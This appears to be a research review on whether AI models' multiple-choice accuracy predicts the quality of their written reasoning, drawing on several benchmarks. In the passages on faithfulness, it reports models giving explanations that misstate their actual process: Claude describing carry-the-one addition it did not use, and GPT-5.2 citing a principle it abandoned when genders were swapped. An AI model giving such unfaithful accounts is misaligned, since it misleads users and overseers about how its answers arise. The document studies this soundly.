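# Does a model's classification accuracy predict the quality of its reasoning?

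## What the two scores measure and how they are linked

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of closed-ended tasks, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as true or false, A to D, or biased or not biased. These tasks are easy to mark because a program can compare the model's choice with an answer key. Developers nonetheless present the scores as evidence of broader ability. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that model announcements and technical reports routinely express progress on "reasoning" benchmarks as a percentage of correct answers.

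Whether a model's accuracy reflects its reasoning ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability its users take it to measure. One reason to doubt that it does is that a model can pick the right option without working anything out. For example, a question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, asks which fallacy argues that a lack of evidence proves something. A model that has stored the definition of "appeal to ignorance" can answer without any further step, and Nwadike and colleagues point out that a person who had never met the term could not derive it from the question.

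### One news story, two scores

*ViLBias* (Raza, Saleh and colleagues, 2024) presents a media-bias benchmark built from real news outlets. Suppose a model receives one of its news stories, with the photograph and the question "Does this content exhibit bias? Please explain your reasoning". The model replies with a label, "biased" or "not biased", and a rationale, its written reasons for the answer. Choosing the label is a closed-ended task, while writing the rationale is open-ended because many different texts could be acceptable.

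Label accuracy is the share of items on which a model gives the correct label, option or final answer. Rationale accuracy is the share of all items, including those the model got wrong, on which a grader accepts the rationale. The grader may be a human expert or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). Graders make mistakes, but the algebra below takes their verdicts as given. Each study sets its own rule for accepting a rationale, so a rationale accuracy of 60% in one study may not mean the same as 60% in another.

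### Sound, grounded and faithful

A rationale is sound when its steps are correct and support its conclusion. It is grounded when the text or image the model received supports it. It is faithful when it reports what actually produced the answer. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

One sample in ViLBias has the caption "A program empowering indigenous women to advocate for their rights". The model's rationale was that the text mentions empowerment while the image shows no visible advocacy, which suggests underrepresentation. Both observations may well be true, so the rationale is grounded, but it is unsound because a photograph without visible advocacy does not amount to slanted coverage. Raza and colleagues also suspect an overgeneralisation.

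A rationale can also be sound but ungrounded. Suppose a model correctly identifies a photograph as showing an older, more violent protest and concludes that its use slants the story. If neither the text nor the image reveals the date, the argument is good but relies on outside knowledge, which the ViLBias grading instructions exclude. Most ungrounded rationales are weaker than this. In *e-ViL*, a benchmark of explanations for questions about images, Kayser and colleagues (2021) describe a stock explanation for the answer "surfing": a person is riding a surfboard on a wave. A model could give this explanation even if the picture shows a dog on the board.

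*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the clearest example of a rationale that is sound and grounded yet unfaithful. It describes how Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. One computational path estimated the rough size of the result while a parallel path determined the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way Claude had added them. A rationale can also be faithful but bad, as the one about the indigenous women's programme was if the missing advocacy really did tip the model towards "biased".

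Studies use "faithfulness" in different senses, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that researchers most often use the word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, but sometimes for an accurate picture of the model's internal process. The "faithfulness" score in ViLBias measures groundedness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word only for accuracy about the internal process and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

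Neither a label score nor a grader's approval measures faithfulness. Researchers have to rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. One test in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) checked whether a model's labels and rationales are equally robust to noisy input. Such a link between labels and rationales is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

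*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether reading a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer to a slightly altered case. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But some explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. A grader who saw only that answer would have had little reason to object, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

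### Four possible outcomes

Faithfulness therefore drops out of the arithmetic, and what remains is the answer, right or wrong, and the rationale, accepted as sound or rejected. Write A for label accuracy and R for rationale accuracy. Write s for soundness among correct answers, the share of correctly answered items whose rationale is also sound, and u for the share of wrongly answered items whose rationale the grader accepts anyway. Every item then falls into one of four cells:

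| | Rationale sound (accepted) | Rationale unsound (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | A·s | A·(1 − s) |
| Answer wrong | (1 − A)·u | (1 − A)·(1 − u) |

Label accuracy is the sum of the top row, regardless of how the items divide between the two columns. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers reviewed model solutions to 146 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The models got 117 final answers right, an accuracy of 80%, but only 58 of those 117 (49.6%) had sound reasoning behind them. Those 58 belong in the top left cell and the other 59 in the top right. In one group of 31 problems, the models answered 13 correctly, and the checkers found sound reasoning behind none of those 13.

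In closed-ended formats, a model can choose the correct answer despite flawed reasoning (the top right cell) in several ways. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) lists lucky guesses, slightly wrong calculations whose result is still closest to the correct option, and questions where the correct option is "something else", which a model can choose because its answer matches none of the others. A wrong answer can come with reasoning graded as sound (the bottom left cell) when a model reasons well but makes a mistake at the end, or when a grader accepts a persuasive case for the wrong answer. The number of items in this cell depends heavily on the grader's rule.

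### The identity and what follows from it

Of N items, a model answers A·N correctly, and the grader accepts the fraction s of those rationales. The model answers (1 − A)·N wrongly, and the grader accepts the fraction u of those. Adding the accepted rationales and dividing by N gives

R = A·s + (1 − A)·u

This is true by definition for any model on any task, provided the labels and rationales come from the same responses. If a study collects labels in one run and rationales in another, as ViLBias does, A must be the label accuracy in the run that produced the rationales.

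Now suppose the grader accepts a rationale only if it supports the true label. An argument that a story is biased cannot support the label "not biased", so a model that picks the wrong label and argues for it will always fail. Leaving aside the odd rationale that contradicts the model's own label, u = 0 and the identity shrinks to R = A·s. Since s cannot exceed 1, R cannot exceed A. The gap between the scores is A·(1 − s), and it opens as soon as one correct answer has a bad rationale. Under such a rule, finding that rationale accuracy is lower than label accuracy is no discovery about models. Only the size of the gap is informative, and even that mixes two things: with s fixed at 0.8, the gap is 12 points for a model with A = 0.60 and 18 points for a model with A = 0.90. Dividing R by A recovers s and removes the confusion. (With a more lenient grader, R can overtake A, which happens when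 (1 − A)·u is larger than A·(1 − s).)

Several benchmarks deliberately give a model credit for its reasoning only when its answer is also right. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced a test of commonsense questions about film stills in which the model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales, and scores only if both are right. BERT, an early language model, chose the right answer 53.9% of the time and, when given the right answer, chose the right rationale 64.5% of the time. Its combined score was 35.0%. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the same kind of rule in automated fact-checking. Label accuracy ignores the evidence a system retrieved, while the stricter FEVER score also requires a complete set of evidence for every claim that the answer key marks as supported or refuted. Kayser and colleagues defined their combined score as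 the task score multiplied by the average explanation score among correct answers. This assumes that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, which they called a simplification.

Other researchers prefer to report s by itself. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) define a "trace error rate" as the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one faulty step, which is 1 − s. They chose this measure because anyone with an answer key can discard wrong answers but would still miss faulty steps behind correct ones.

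The identity also means that label accuracy and rationale accuracy can correlate perfectly even when much of the reasoning is bad. If u = 0 and s is the same for every model, R is a constant times A, so all the models lie on a straight line through the origin. The Pearson correlation (which measures how closely points follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit) is then 1, whether s is 0.9 or 0.1. For example, if s = 0.5, three models with label accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 have rationale accuracies of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The rationale scores rank the models exactly as the label scores do, although half of all the correct answers rest on bad reasoning.

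Medical statisticians call this "mathematical coupling". *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have a higher mortality* describes it as the case in which one variable contains all or part of another, so that standard tests of their relation mislead. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive* demonstrates the problem with random numbers. The researchers simulated 100 values each of resting and total energy use, with practically no correlation between them (r = 0.02). They then calculated activity energy by subtracting resting from total, and the subtraction alone produced a negative correlation between resting and activity energy.

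In practice, s varies. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small models on three question sets and counted a correct answer as flawed if its reasoning score fell below 0.8. The share of correct answers that were flawed averaged 50% for Mistral-7B, 55% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B, even though Qwen is a relatively strong model. Its longer reasoning chains may have given it more chances to make errors.

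This variation weakens the built-in correlation but doesn't remove it. Because R = A·s, log R = log A + log s. If s is unrelated to A, and log s has half the standard deviation of log A, the correlation between log A and log R is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. With equal standard deviations, it is still about 0.71. The two scores can therefore correlate strongly even if how often models are right is unrelated to how well they reason when they are right.

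### Two questions in one

Suppose model X has A = 0.80 and s = 0.70, model Y has A = 0.70 and s = 0.90, and u = 0 for both. Out of 100 items, X gets 80 right and gives sound reasons for 56 of those, so R = 0.56. Y gets 70 right and gives sound reasons for 63 of those, so R = 0.63. A buyer who went by label accuracy would choose X, even though Y gives sound reasons more often.

The order reverses only when Y's advantage in soundness is proportionally larger than X's advantage in accuracy, and real differences are often too small for that. On one of the three datasets that Kayser and colleagues used, RVT had the lowest task score of the four models (68.6) and the second-best explanations for its correct answers (67.1), but its overall score was still the lowest (46.0).

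"Does accuracy predict reasoning?" can thus mean two things. One is whether models that score better on labels also reason better, which concerns how models rank. The other is whether a particular correct answer that a user is looking at rests on sound reasoning. For an answer picked at random from a model's correct ones, the probability of sound reasoning is s, which is 70% for X and 90% for Y. We can't work out s from a correlation across models, as the three models with a perfect correlation and s = 0.5 show.

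Researchers who study automatic scoring of text found the same split earlier. *System-level* correlation averages each model's scores over all items and then correlates the averages (*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, 2026). *Sample-level* correlation compares the models' outputs on each item separately and then averages the coefficients. The two can differ widely. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites the case of BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was above 0.9 across whole systems but below 0.5 across individual segments. BLEU could therefore rank translation systems well but still be a poor guide to the quality of a given sentence's translation.

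## Comparing models: do better classifiers give better reasons?

Researchers test whether more accurate classifiers also reason better by scoring several models on both classification and reasoning, then comparing the scores. Raza and colleagues did this for media bias and concluded that strong classifiers also tend to be strong reasoners. Their data support a weaker conclusion than their correlation of 0.91 suggests, because much of that correlation comes from how they graded the rationales.

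### How ViLBias produced its labels and grades

The benchmark contains 40,945 news texts with their photographs, from outlets such as CNN, the BBC and Al Jazeera. Three vision-language models (LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V) supplied the labels and rationales. Each model answered three times per item, its majority answer counted as its vote, and the majority of the three models' votes became the label. Twelve reviewers, from undergraduates to senior researchers, rated the results as acceptable, in need of improvement or incorrect. After several rounds of prompt changes, the automated labels agreed with expert judgements at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

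The answer key is therefore mostly the majority vote of three fairly small models, with human review added. It labels 22,974 of the items as biased, so a program that always answered "biased" would be right about 56% of the time. The tested models were right 63% to 77% of the time, and some of their correct labels were probably luck.

Raza and colleagues tested five vision-language models, all now several generations old. Phi-3-Vision, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaMA-3.2-11B have public weights, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro are closed. The prompt contained only the question in the zero-shot setting and added five solved examples in the five-shot setting. For the tuned setting, they trained Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.6 further on the benchmark's data. They measured label accuracy in a separate run in which the models gave only a label.

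In ViLBias, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each rationale, given the true label and the model's label, and returned two yes-or-no grades. For rationale accuracy, it assessed whether the rationale's claims, if true, would support the true label. For groundedness, it checked whether the cues cited in the rationale appear in the text or image. Rationale accuracy is therefore a looser standard than soundness, since a rationale that invents a loaded headline could meet it and fail only on groundedness.

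### The two scores side by side

The published tables contain twelve pairs of scores. The last column estimates s, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, by dividing rationale accuracy by label accuracy.

| Model | Regime | Label accuracy (%) | Rationale accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Vision | zero-shot | 69.8 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 0.83 |
| | five-shot | 70.5 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
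| | tuned | 74.0 | 67.9 | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | zero-shot | 62.7 | 52.4 | 10.3 | 0.84 |
| | five-shot | 65.2 | 55.8 | 9.4 | 0.86 |
| | tuned | 76.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | zero-shot | 68.4 | 59.6 | 8.8 | 0.87 |
| | five-shot | 72.1 | 65.4 | 6.7 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | zero-shot | 72.9 | 65.1 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
| | five-shot | 77.2 | 70.8 | 6.4 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | zero-shot | 71.5 | 63.4 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
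| | five-shot | 76.9 | 70.2 | 6.7 | 0.91 |

Raza and colleagues report that reasoning lags classification by 6 to 12 points, which matches the gaps in the table. They also report a correlation of 0.91, but the twelve pairs give r = 0.98, with a slope of about 1.28 points of rationale accuracy per point of label accuracy. The correlations may differ because the published one includes configurations missing from the tables, such as a tuned GPT-4o mentioned in the text.

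Whichever figure is right, it rests on less evidence than twelve points would normally provide, because the points are not all independent. Five models, including GPT-4o mini, each contribute two points, one with five examples in the prompt and one with none. A fairer test compares the five models under the same prompting condition, which gives a correlation of 0.96 for zero-shot and above 0.99 for five-shot. With only five models, though, the usual 95% interval around 0.96 runs from about 0.5 to almost 1.

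The two scores also rank the models almost identically. The only pair that changes order is Phi-3-Vision and LLaMA-3.2-11B. When given no examples, Phi-3-Vision scores 1.4 points higher than LLaMA-3.2-11B on labels but 1.4 points lower on rationales.

### How much of the correlation the scoring rule builds in

The ViLBias judge fails any rationale that argues for the wrong label, so u is close to 0 and rationale accuracy is roughly A·s. In the table, s varies from 0.83 to 0.92, and its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is about 0.53 times that of label accuracy. If this variation were unrelated to label accuracy, the expected correlation between the two scores would still be 1/√(1 + 0.53²), or about 0.88. This scoring rule would therefore produce a correlation of roughly 0.9 even if more accurate models were no better at justifying their correct answers.

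If s stayed at its average of 0.885, each extra point of label accuracy would bring 0.885 points of rationale accuracy, but the slope in the data is 1.28. The slope is steeper because s rises with label accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85 across the twelve pairs. The division by A can't easily explain this correlation, because a model that got a few labels right by luck would have a higher A and therefore a lower R/A, which pushes the correlation down.

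The better classifiers in ViLBias justified a larger share of their correct labels. Part of that pattern comes from the same models improving on both scores once they had examples or training. Among the five zero-shot models, the correlation between label accuracy and s is 0.73, and LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision have nearly the same s although Phi-3-Vision's label accuracy is 7 points higher.

Groundedness offers another check because a rationale can cite real cues and still argue for the wrong label. Phi-3-Vision's zero-shot groundedness (71.0%), for example, is higher than its label accuracy. The two measures are not mathematically tied, yet they correlate at 0.95 across the twelve pairs. This is better evidence of a real link than the headline figure. However, GPT-4o had the true label and gave both grades in the same reply, so it may have checked cues more leniently when a rationale argued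 for the right label.

### What further training changed

Raza and colleagues also report that instruction tuning narrows the gap between the two scores. For Phi-3-Vision, the gap fell from 11.6 points to 6.1, and estimated s rose from 0.83 to 0.92. For LLaVA-1.6, the gap fell from 10.3 points to 7.6, and estimated s rose from 0.84 to 0.90. On these figures, the improvement in s is real and not a by-product of better labels. If s had not changed, the rise in label accuracy would have widened the gap to more than 12 points for both models.

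The cause of the improvement is less clear. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares general instruction tuning with extra training on one task, and doesn't show how instruction tuning affects an untuned model. The extra training also used the benchmark's own rationales, written by models that included Phi-3-Vision and one from the LLaVA family. Both tuned models may have learned what an acceptable rationale looks like in this benchmark without getting better at judging news stories.

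The five-shot results fit that reading. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, without any training, narrowed the gap for every model. The examples account for 3.8 of the 5.5 points by which the gap eventually shrank for Phi-3-Vision, but only 0.9 of the 2.7 points for LLaVA-1.6.

In a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper, the gap between classification and rationale scores widened instead after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. This comparison measures classification by F1, which combines the share of flagged stories that are biased with the share of biased stories that the model flags. For the three public models, F1 was 7 to 10 points higher than rationale accuracy before training and 13 to 14 points higher after full fine-tuning. LLaVA-1.6 reached a higher F1 with full fine-tuning than with instruction tuning (78.8 against 75.0) but a lower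 rationale accuracy (65.5% against 68.5%). F1 is not a share of correct answers, so these gaps can't be used in the identity. Still, whether tuning narrows the gap depends on the kind of tuning and the choice of classification score.

The text also reports the narrowing for closed-source models, citing a tuned GPT-4o with a rationale accuracy of close to 79%. Readers can't check this because the tables include no tuned closed-source model, and GPT-4o would have been grading its own rationales. The tuning result therefore rests on two small models, with no comparison group trained on labels alone. Controlled training studies can better separate those effects.

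### When the label is part of the explanation score

*What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues, 2020) reported an even higher correlation, 0.98, between answer accuracy and explanation accuracy. The paper presented QUARTET, a system that answers questions about processes, such as how an illness would affect a rabbit population. It answers "more", "less" or "no effect". Its explanation gives up to two sentences from the passage that link cause and effect, and the direction in which the change pushes them. The researchers took the correlation to show that models answer better when they have to explain.

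Their explanation accuracy is the average of four scores: one for each of the two supporting sentences, one for the direction, and one for the final answer. The answer therefore makes up a quarter of the score they correlated it with. For the six systems whose component scores they published, the correlation is 0.95 when the average includes the answer and 0.90 when it doesn't.

Even the 0.90 correlation partly reflects how the questions are scored and which systems were compared. In 41.8% of the questions, the right answer is "no effect" and the right explanation is empty, so a system that predicts "no effect" gets all four components right. A baseline that always predicts "no effect" therefore scores 41.8% on every component. The six systems include that baseline, a random guesser and a model that was shown only half of each question. These weak systems score badly on everything, which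 raises the correlation.

Despite the correlation of 0.98, the system with more accurate answers was not always better at finding the right evidence. A version of BERT that the researchers trained for answer accuracy got 75% of the answers right but found the first supporting sentence only 39% of the time, less often than the baseline that always predicts "no effect". A rival system that treated the task as tagging sentences was 17 points worse than BERT on answers but nearly 4 points better at finding that sentence. QUARTET, which learned all the components together, scored 82% on answers and 69% on the first sentence.

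### Strict and lenient grading

The grader's strictness can change the result even when the model's outputs stay the same. Saparov and He (2022) showed this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* with a set of logic puzzles called PrOntoQA. A typical puzzle states that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat, then asks whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers "True" or "False". Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a program can translate the reasoning back into formal logic and check each step without a human or LLM judge.

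The researchers counted a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, and they tried several definitions of "acceptable":

- The strict definition allows only steps that apply one deduction rule at a time and stay on the path of the reference proof. The model has to write that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that Fae is a carnivore, and so on.
- A more lenient definition lets the model skip a step, for example by going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore".
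- A different relaxation accepts steps that need an additional rule, such as first concluding that every cat is not herbivorous.
- The most lenient definition accepts both kinds of departure.

Saparov and He plotted label accuracy against proof accuracy for 48 experiments, each with 400 puzzles, on OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era. Label accuracy tracked proof accuracy poorly under the strict measure and best under the most lenient one. Most of the improvement came from allowing skipped steps, as allowing the extra deduction rule alone helped little.

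A strict rule makes s in the identity depend on habits that have little to do with getting the answer right. Models sometimes skipped steps, as people do when they explain something familiar. When the puzzles used real animals and true facts, the best model could rely on facts it had already learned and leave steps out. Its answers were right and its arguments reasonable, but the strict definition counted the arguments as wrong. The lenient definition removes that source of variation, so proof accuracy again tracks label accuracy.

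Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning and that the most lenient proof score is the most suitable one. This is somewhat circular, because they preferred the lenient score partly because it agreed with the labels, then used that agreement to justify using label accuracy. The lenient score does have an independent justification, since a skipped but valid step is not an error. The 48 points also mix six models and many puzzle settings, including proof length and sentence order, so some of the agreement arises because hard puzzles lower both scores.

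Their results would have been different again if they had graded single steps rather than whole proofs, because a grader who only checked whether each step followed from the previous ones would have given high marks to reasoning that never reached the answer. In the longest puzzles with invented concepts, 93.2% of the steps were strictly valid, yet the best model's accuracy fell to chance when the sentences were in the harder order. Its typical mistake was to take a valid step that didn't help answer the question, such as proving that Fae is a mammal when the question was about diet.

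### Grading the reasoning without the answer

If grading reasoning by a rule that depends on the right answer inflates the correlation, a rule that ignores the answer should lower it. Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?*, left the correctness of the final answer out of the reasoning score so that they could distinguish models that understand a problem but make a mistake at the end from models that guess well. Their benchmark, FoMER, has 1,112 questions about robots and physical tasks, such as what a robot holding an onion in a supermarket should do next. GPT-4o compared each model's reasoning with a reference and scored it on ten criteria, including safety, spatial reasoning and invented steps.

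Averaged over FoMER's ten subsets, the correlation between the nine models' answer and reasoning scores is 0.72. All nine models score higher on reasoning than on answers, by between 10 and 20 points. In ViLBias, by contrast, rationale accuracy was lower than label accuracy for every model, which Raza and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of writing correct and grounded rationales. Part of this reversal comes from FoMER's scale, on which a rationale can earn partial credit for each criterion. A "reasoning gap" in either direction can therefore come from the marking scheme.

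Dissanayake and colleagues point out two models that don't fit the general pattern. Video-R1 had the lowest answer score of the nine models (46%) but reasoned fairly well (66%), while Cosmos-R1 answered better (53%) and reasoned worse (63%). The reversal is small, since Video-R1's reasoning score was only 3 points higher than Cosmos-R1's and ranked sixth of the nine.

Another problem is that Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the nine models tested, wrote the reference rationales, which people then checked and corrected. Several criteria reward similarity to these references. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's reasoning score equals that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (72%), although Gemini scored almost 6 points higher on its answers. Some of the mismatch between answer and reasoning scores may therefore arise because the benchmark favors Qwen's style of explanation.

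### Different questions and different responses

In the studies so far, the models explained their answers to the same questions on which they were scored. Law exams make it possible to measure accuracy and reasoning on different questions. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams from the University of Zurich, some with multiple-choice questions and others with open questions that require a written legal argument. Three LLM judges compared each written answer with a professor's reference answer, and the lowest of their scores counted. In a check on 50 answers, this score was usually closer to the average of two legal experts' scores than a third expert's score was.

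Eleven models appear under the same name in the results for open questions and for multiple-choice questions with 16 options, and their scores on the two have a correlation of 0.72. Including a twelfth, DeepSeek's V3.2 reasoning model, which has slightly different names in the two lists, would raise the correlation to 0.78. Since the questions are different, a correct choice can't contribute directly to the score for written reasoning. The correlation instead reflects that models that know more law, or are more capable in general, tend to do better on both.

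That tendency has large exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same on multiple choice (28.9% and 29.7%), but 27 and 52 out of 100 on open questions. Google's small Gemma-3-12B got 14.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, not far above the 6% expected from guessing, but its written answers scored as well as those of Llama-3.3-70B, which got 26.1% on multiple choice. Each model answered more than 2,500 open questions, so random error in single grades can't explain differences of this size. Fan and colleagues suggest that multilingual training helped Gemma's written answers, since most of the questions are in German.

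The number of answer options also affects the comparison. Fan and colleagues gave seven of the stronger models the same 385 questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. DeepSeek-V3 was third with 4 options (58.6%) and last with 32 (16.0%). The correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and open-question scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across the four versions, without a steady trend. Seven models are too few to show which number of options is best, but a correlation between label accuracy and reasoning evidently depends on how the researchers built the label task as well as on how they graded the reasoning.

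The lowest agreement comes from a study that also changed which responses the judge graded. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine public models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six question sets covering mathematics, science and common sense. Accuracy came from one answer per question. For the reasoning score, each model produced 16 attempts per question, and the researchers kept the 10% of attempts in which the model was most confident, measured by the probabilities it gave its least certain words. GPT-4o-mini then graded a sample of these for consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps and factual grounding. The researchers chose confident attempts because many deployed systems select the response in which a model is most confident, so users will get that reasoning.

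The correlation between accuracy and this filtered score is 0.70, but it depends on one model. Gemma-7B was far behind the others on both accuracy (25%) and reasoning (26 out of 100). Among the other eight models, the correlation is −0.16. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of the nine models but only seventh on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a very small model, was eighth on accuracy and second on reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen2.5-Math both got 63.6% of the answers right, but their reasoning scores were 94.0 and 77.5.

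These reversals don't all mean that accurate models reason badly, because choosing the most confident attempts changes what the score measures. A weak model may be confident only when it reasons well, in which case the filter removes its failures. By contrast, Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident attempts were right 79% of the time, the highest share of all, but many contained a short correct solution followed by endless repetition, which raised the measured confidence and lowered the grade. Pathak and colleagues found that a model's filtered score on one question set correlates only moderately with its accuracy on another, at 0.42 on average.

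### Why the correlations differ

The table below lists the recalculated figures. The fourth column counts the pairs of models that the two scores rank in the same order, which is easier to interpret than a correlation when choosing between two models. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

| Study | Models compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order | Does a high reasoning score require the right answer? |
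|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | 5, zero-shot | 0.96 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Rajagopal and colleagues | 6, answer removed from the score | 0.90 | 14 of 15 | On "no effect" questions |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 9 | 0.72 | 27 of 36 | No |
| Fan and colleagues | 11 | 0.72 | 40 of 55 | No, the questions differ |
| Pathak and colleagues | 9 | 0.70 | 20 of 36 | Not by rule, but the judge knows the answer |

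The correlations are highest where a wrong answer automatically lowers a model's reasoning score. Elsewhere they cluster around 0.7, so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in reasoning scores. This contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. With nine models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and models from the same family are not independent of one another. The studies also differ in subject, judge and scale, not just in grading rule.

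The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. A very weak system, such as Gemma-7B or the random guesser in the QUARTET comparison, does badly on both scores and can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Comparing only models with similar accuracy lowers the correlation, because there is little variation in accuracy to correlate with reasoning quality. The pair counts are therefore useful alongside the correlations. FoMER and the filtered-reasoning study have almost the same correlation, but the more accurate model was also the better reasoner in 75% of the pairs in FoMER and only 56% of those in the filtered-reasoning study.

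Studies also differ in how large a lead in accuracy must be before it reliably predicts better reasoning. In FoMER, whenever one model's answer score was more than 7 points higher than another's, its reasoning score was higher too. In the law exams, GPT-5-nano scored 17 points higher than the Swiss model Apertus-70B on multiple choice but 7 points lower on written answers. Among the most confident attempts that Pathak and colleagues graded, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B differed by 31 points in accuracy, yet the less accurate model reasoned better.

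## Asking the same question with and without answer options

The multiple-choice and open questions in the law exams cover different material, so the exams can't show how the answer options affect a model's score. Researchers can isolate that effect by asking each question once with the options and once without. Any change in the score then comes from the format or from how a grader marks the free answers.

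Most studies of this kind are seriously limited because they accept a free answer if it matches the key, and that answer may be a single name or number. When a model writes the right city without seeing any options, nobody has examined the reasoning behind its answer. Such studies mainly test whether a model can produce an answer that it can pick from a list.

### Rankings that mostly held

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions from same-day BBC News stories, such as which city would host the next round of Ukraine–Russia peace talks. Their main test offered five options per question. To check the effect of the options, they asked a single day's questions both with and without them, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and between 70.2% and 71.1%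 right without them, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the free answers against the answer key.

The order of the six chatbots stayed the same under all three judges. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22 points without options, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, so removing the options widened the gaps between them. This is good evidence that multiple choice can rank chatbots on short factual answers. We can infer little about reasoning from it, since more than 70% of the errors in the main test occurred because a chatbot failed to find the right source.

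*RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 677 trick questions from a Chinese internet forum, such as why a laptop's fan is still loud after its owner has pressed the mute button. In the open version, the model replies freely and three LLM judges score how well it handles the faulty premise, from 0 to 4. In the two-choice version, the model sees one good and one bad reply and is asked to pick the better one. Across all the models, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.909.

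Much of that correlation comes from three small models that scored close to chance on the two-choice version and lowest on the open one. Without them, the correlation among the other 13 models in the published results is about 0.75. Among the seven models that scored above 50 out of 100 on the open version, it is −0.43. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the best replies of all 16 models but came ninth at choosing between replies, while GPT-4o came sixth at writing and second at choosing. The same judges graded the open replies and determined which reply counted as the good one in the two-choice version, which probably raises the correlation.

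### Rankings that changed

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In answer matching, the tested model sees only the question, and a second model that has the correct answer decides whether the tested model's answer means the same thing. Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and several models changed rank.

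GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their developers had tuned for chat, rose in the rankings when models answered without answer options. Some models with public weights fell markedly, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Chandak and colleagues suggest that chat tuning improves free-form answers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

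The comparison also covers an unusual selection of questions. Many multiple-choice questions have no single answer without the options, so human reviewers discarded more than half of the questions. Those that remain lean towards science and mathematics. The rank changes might be larger or smaller on the discarded questions, but we can't tell which with this method.

In a separate test on hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues checked whether models got the same questions right in both formats. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and found only 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked correct with options on a problem it couldn't solve without them.

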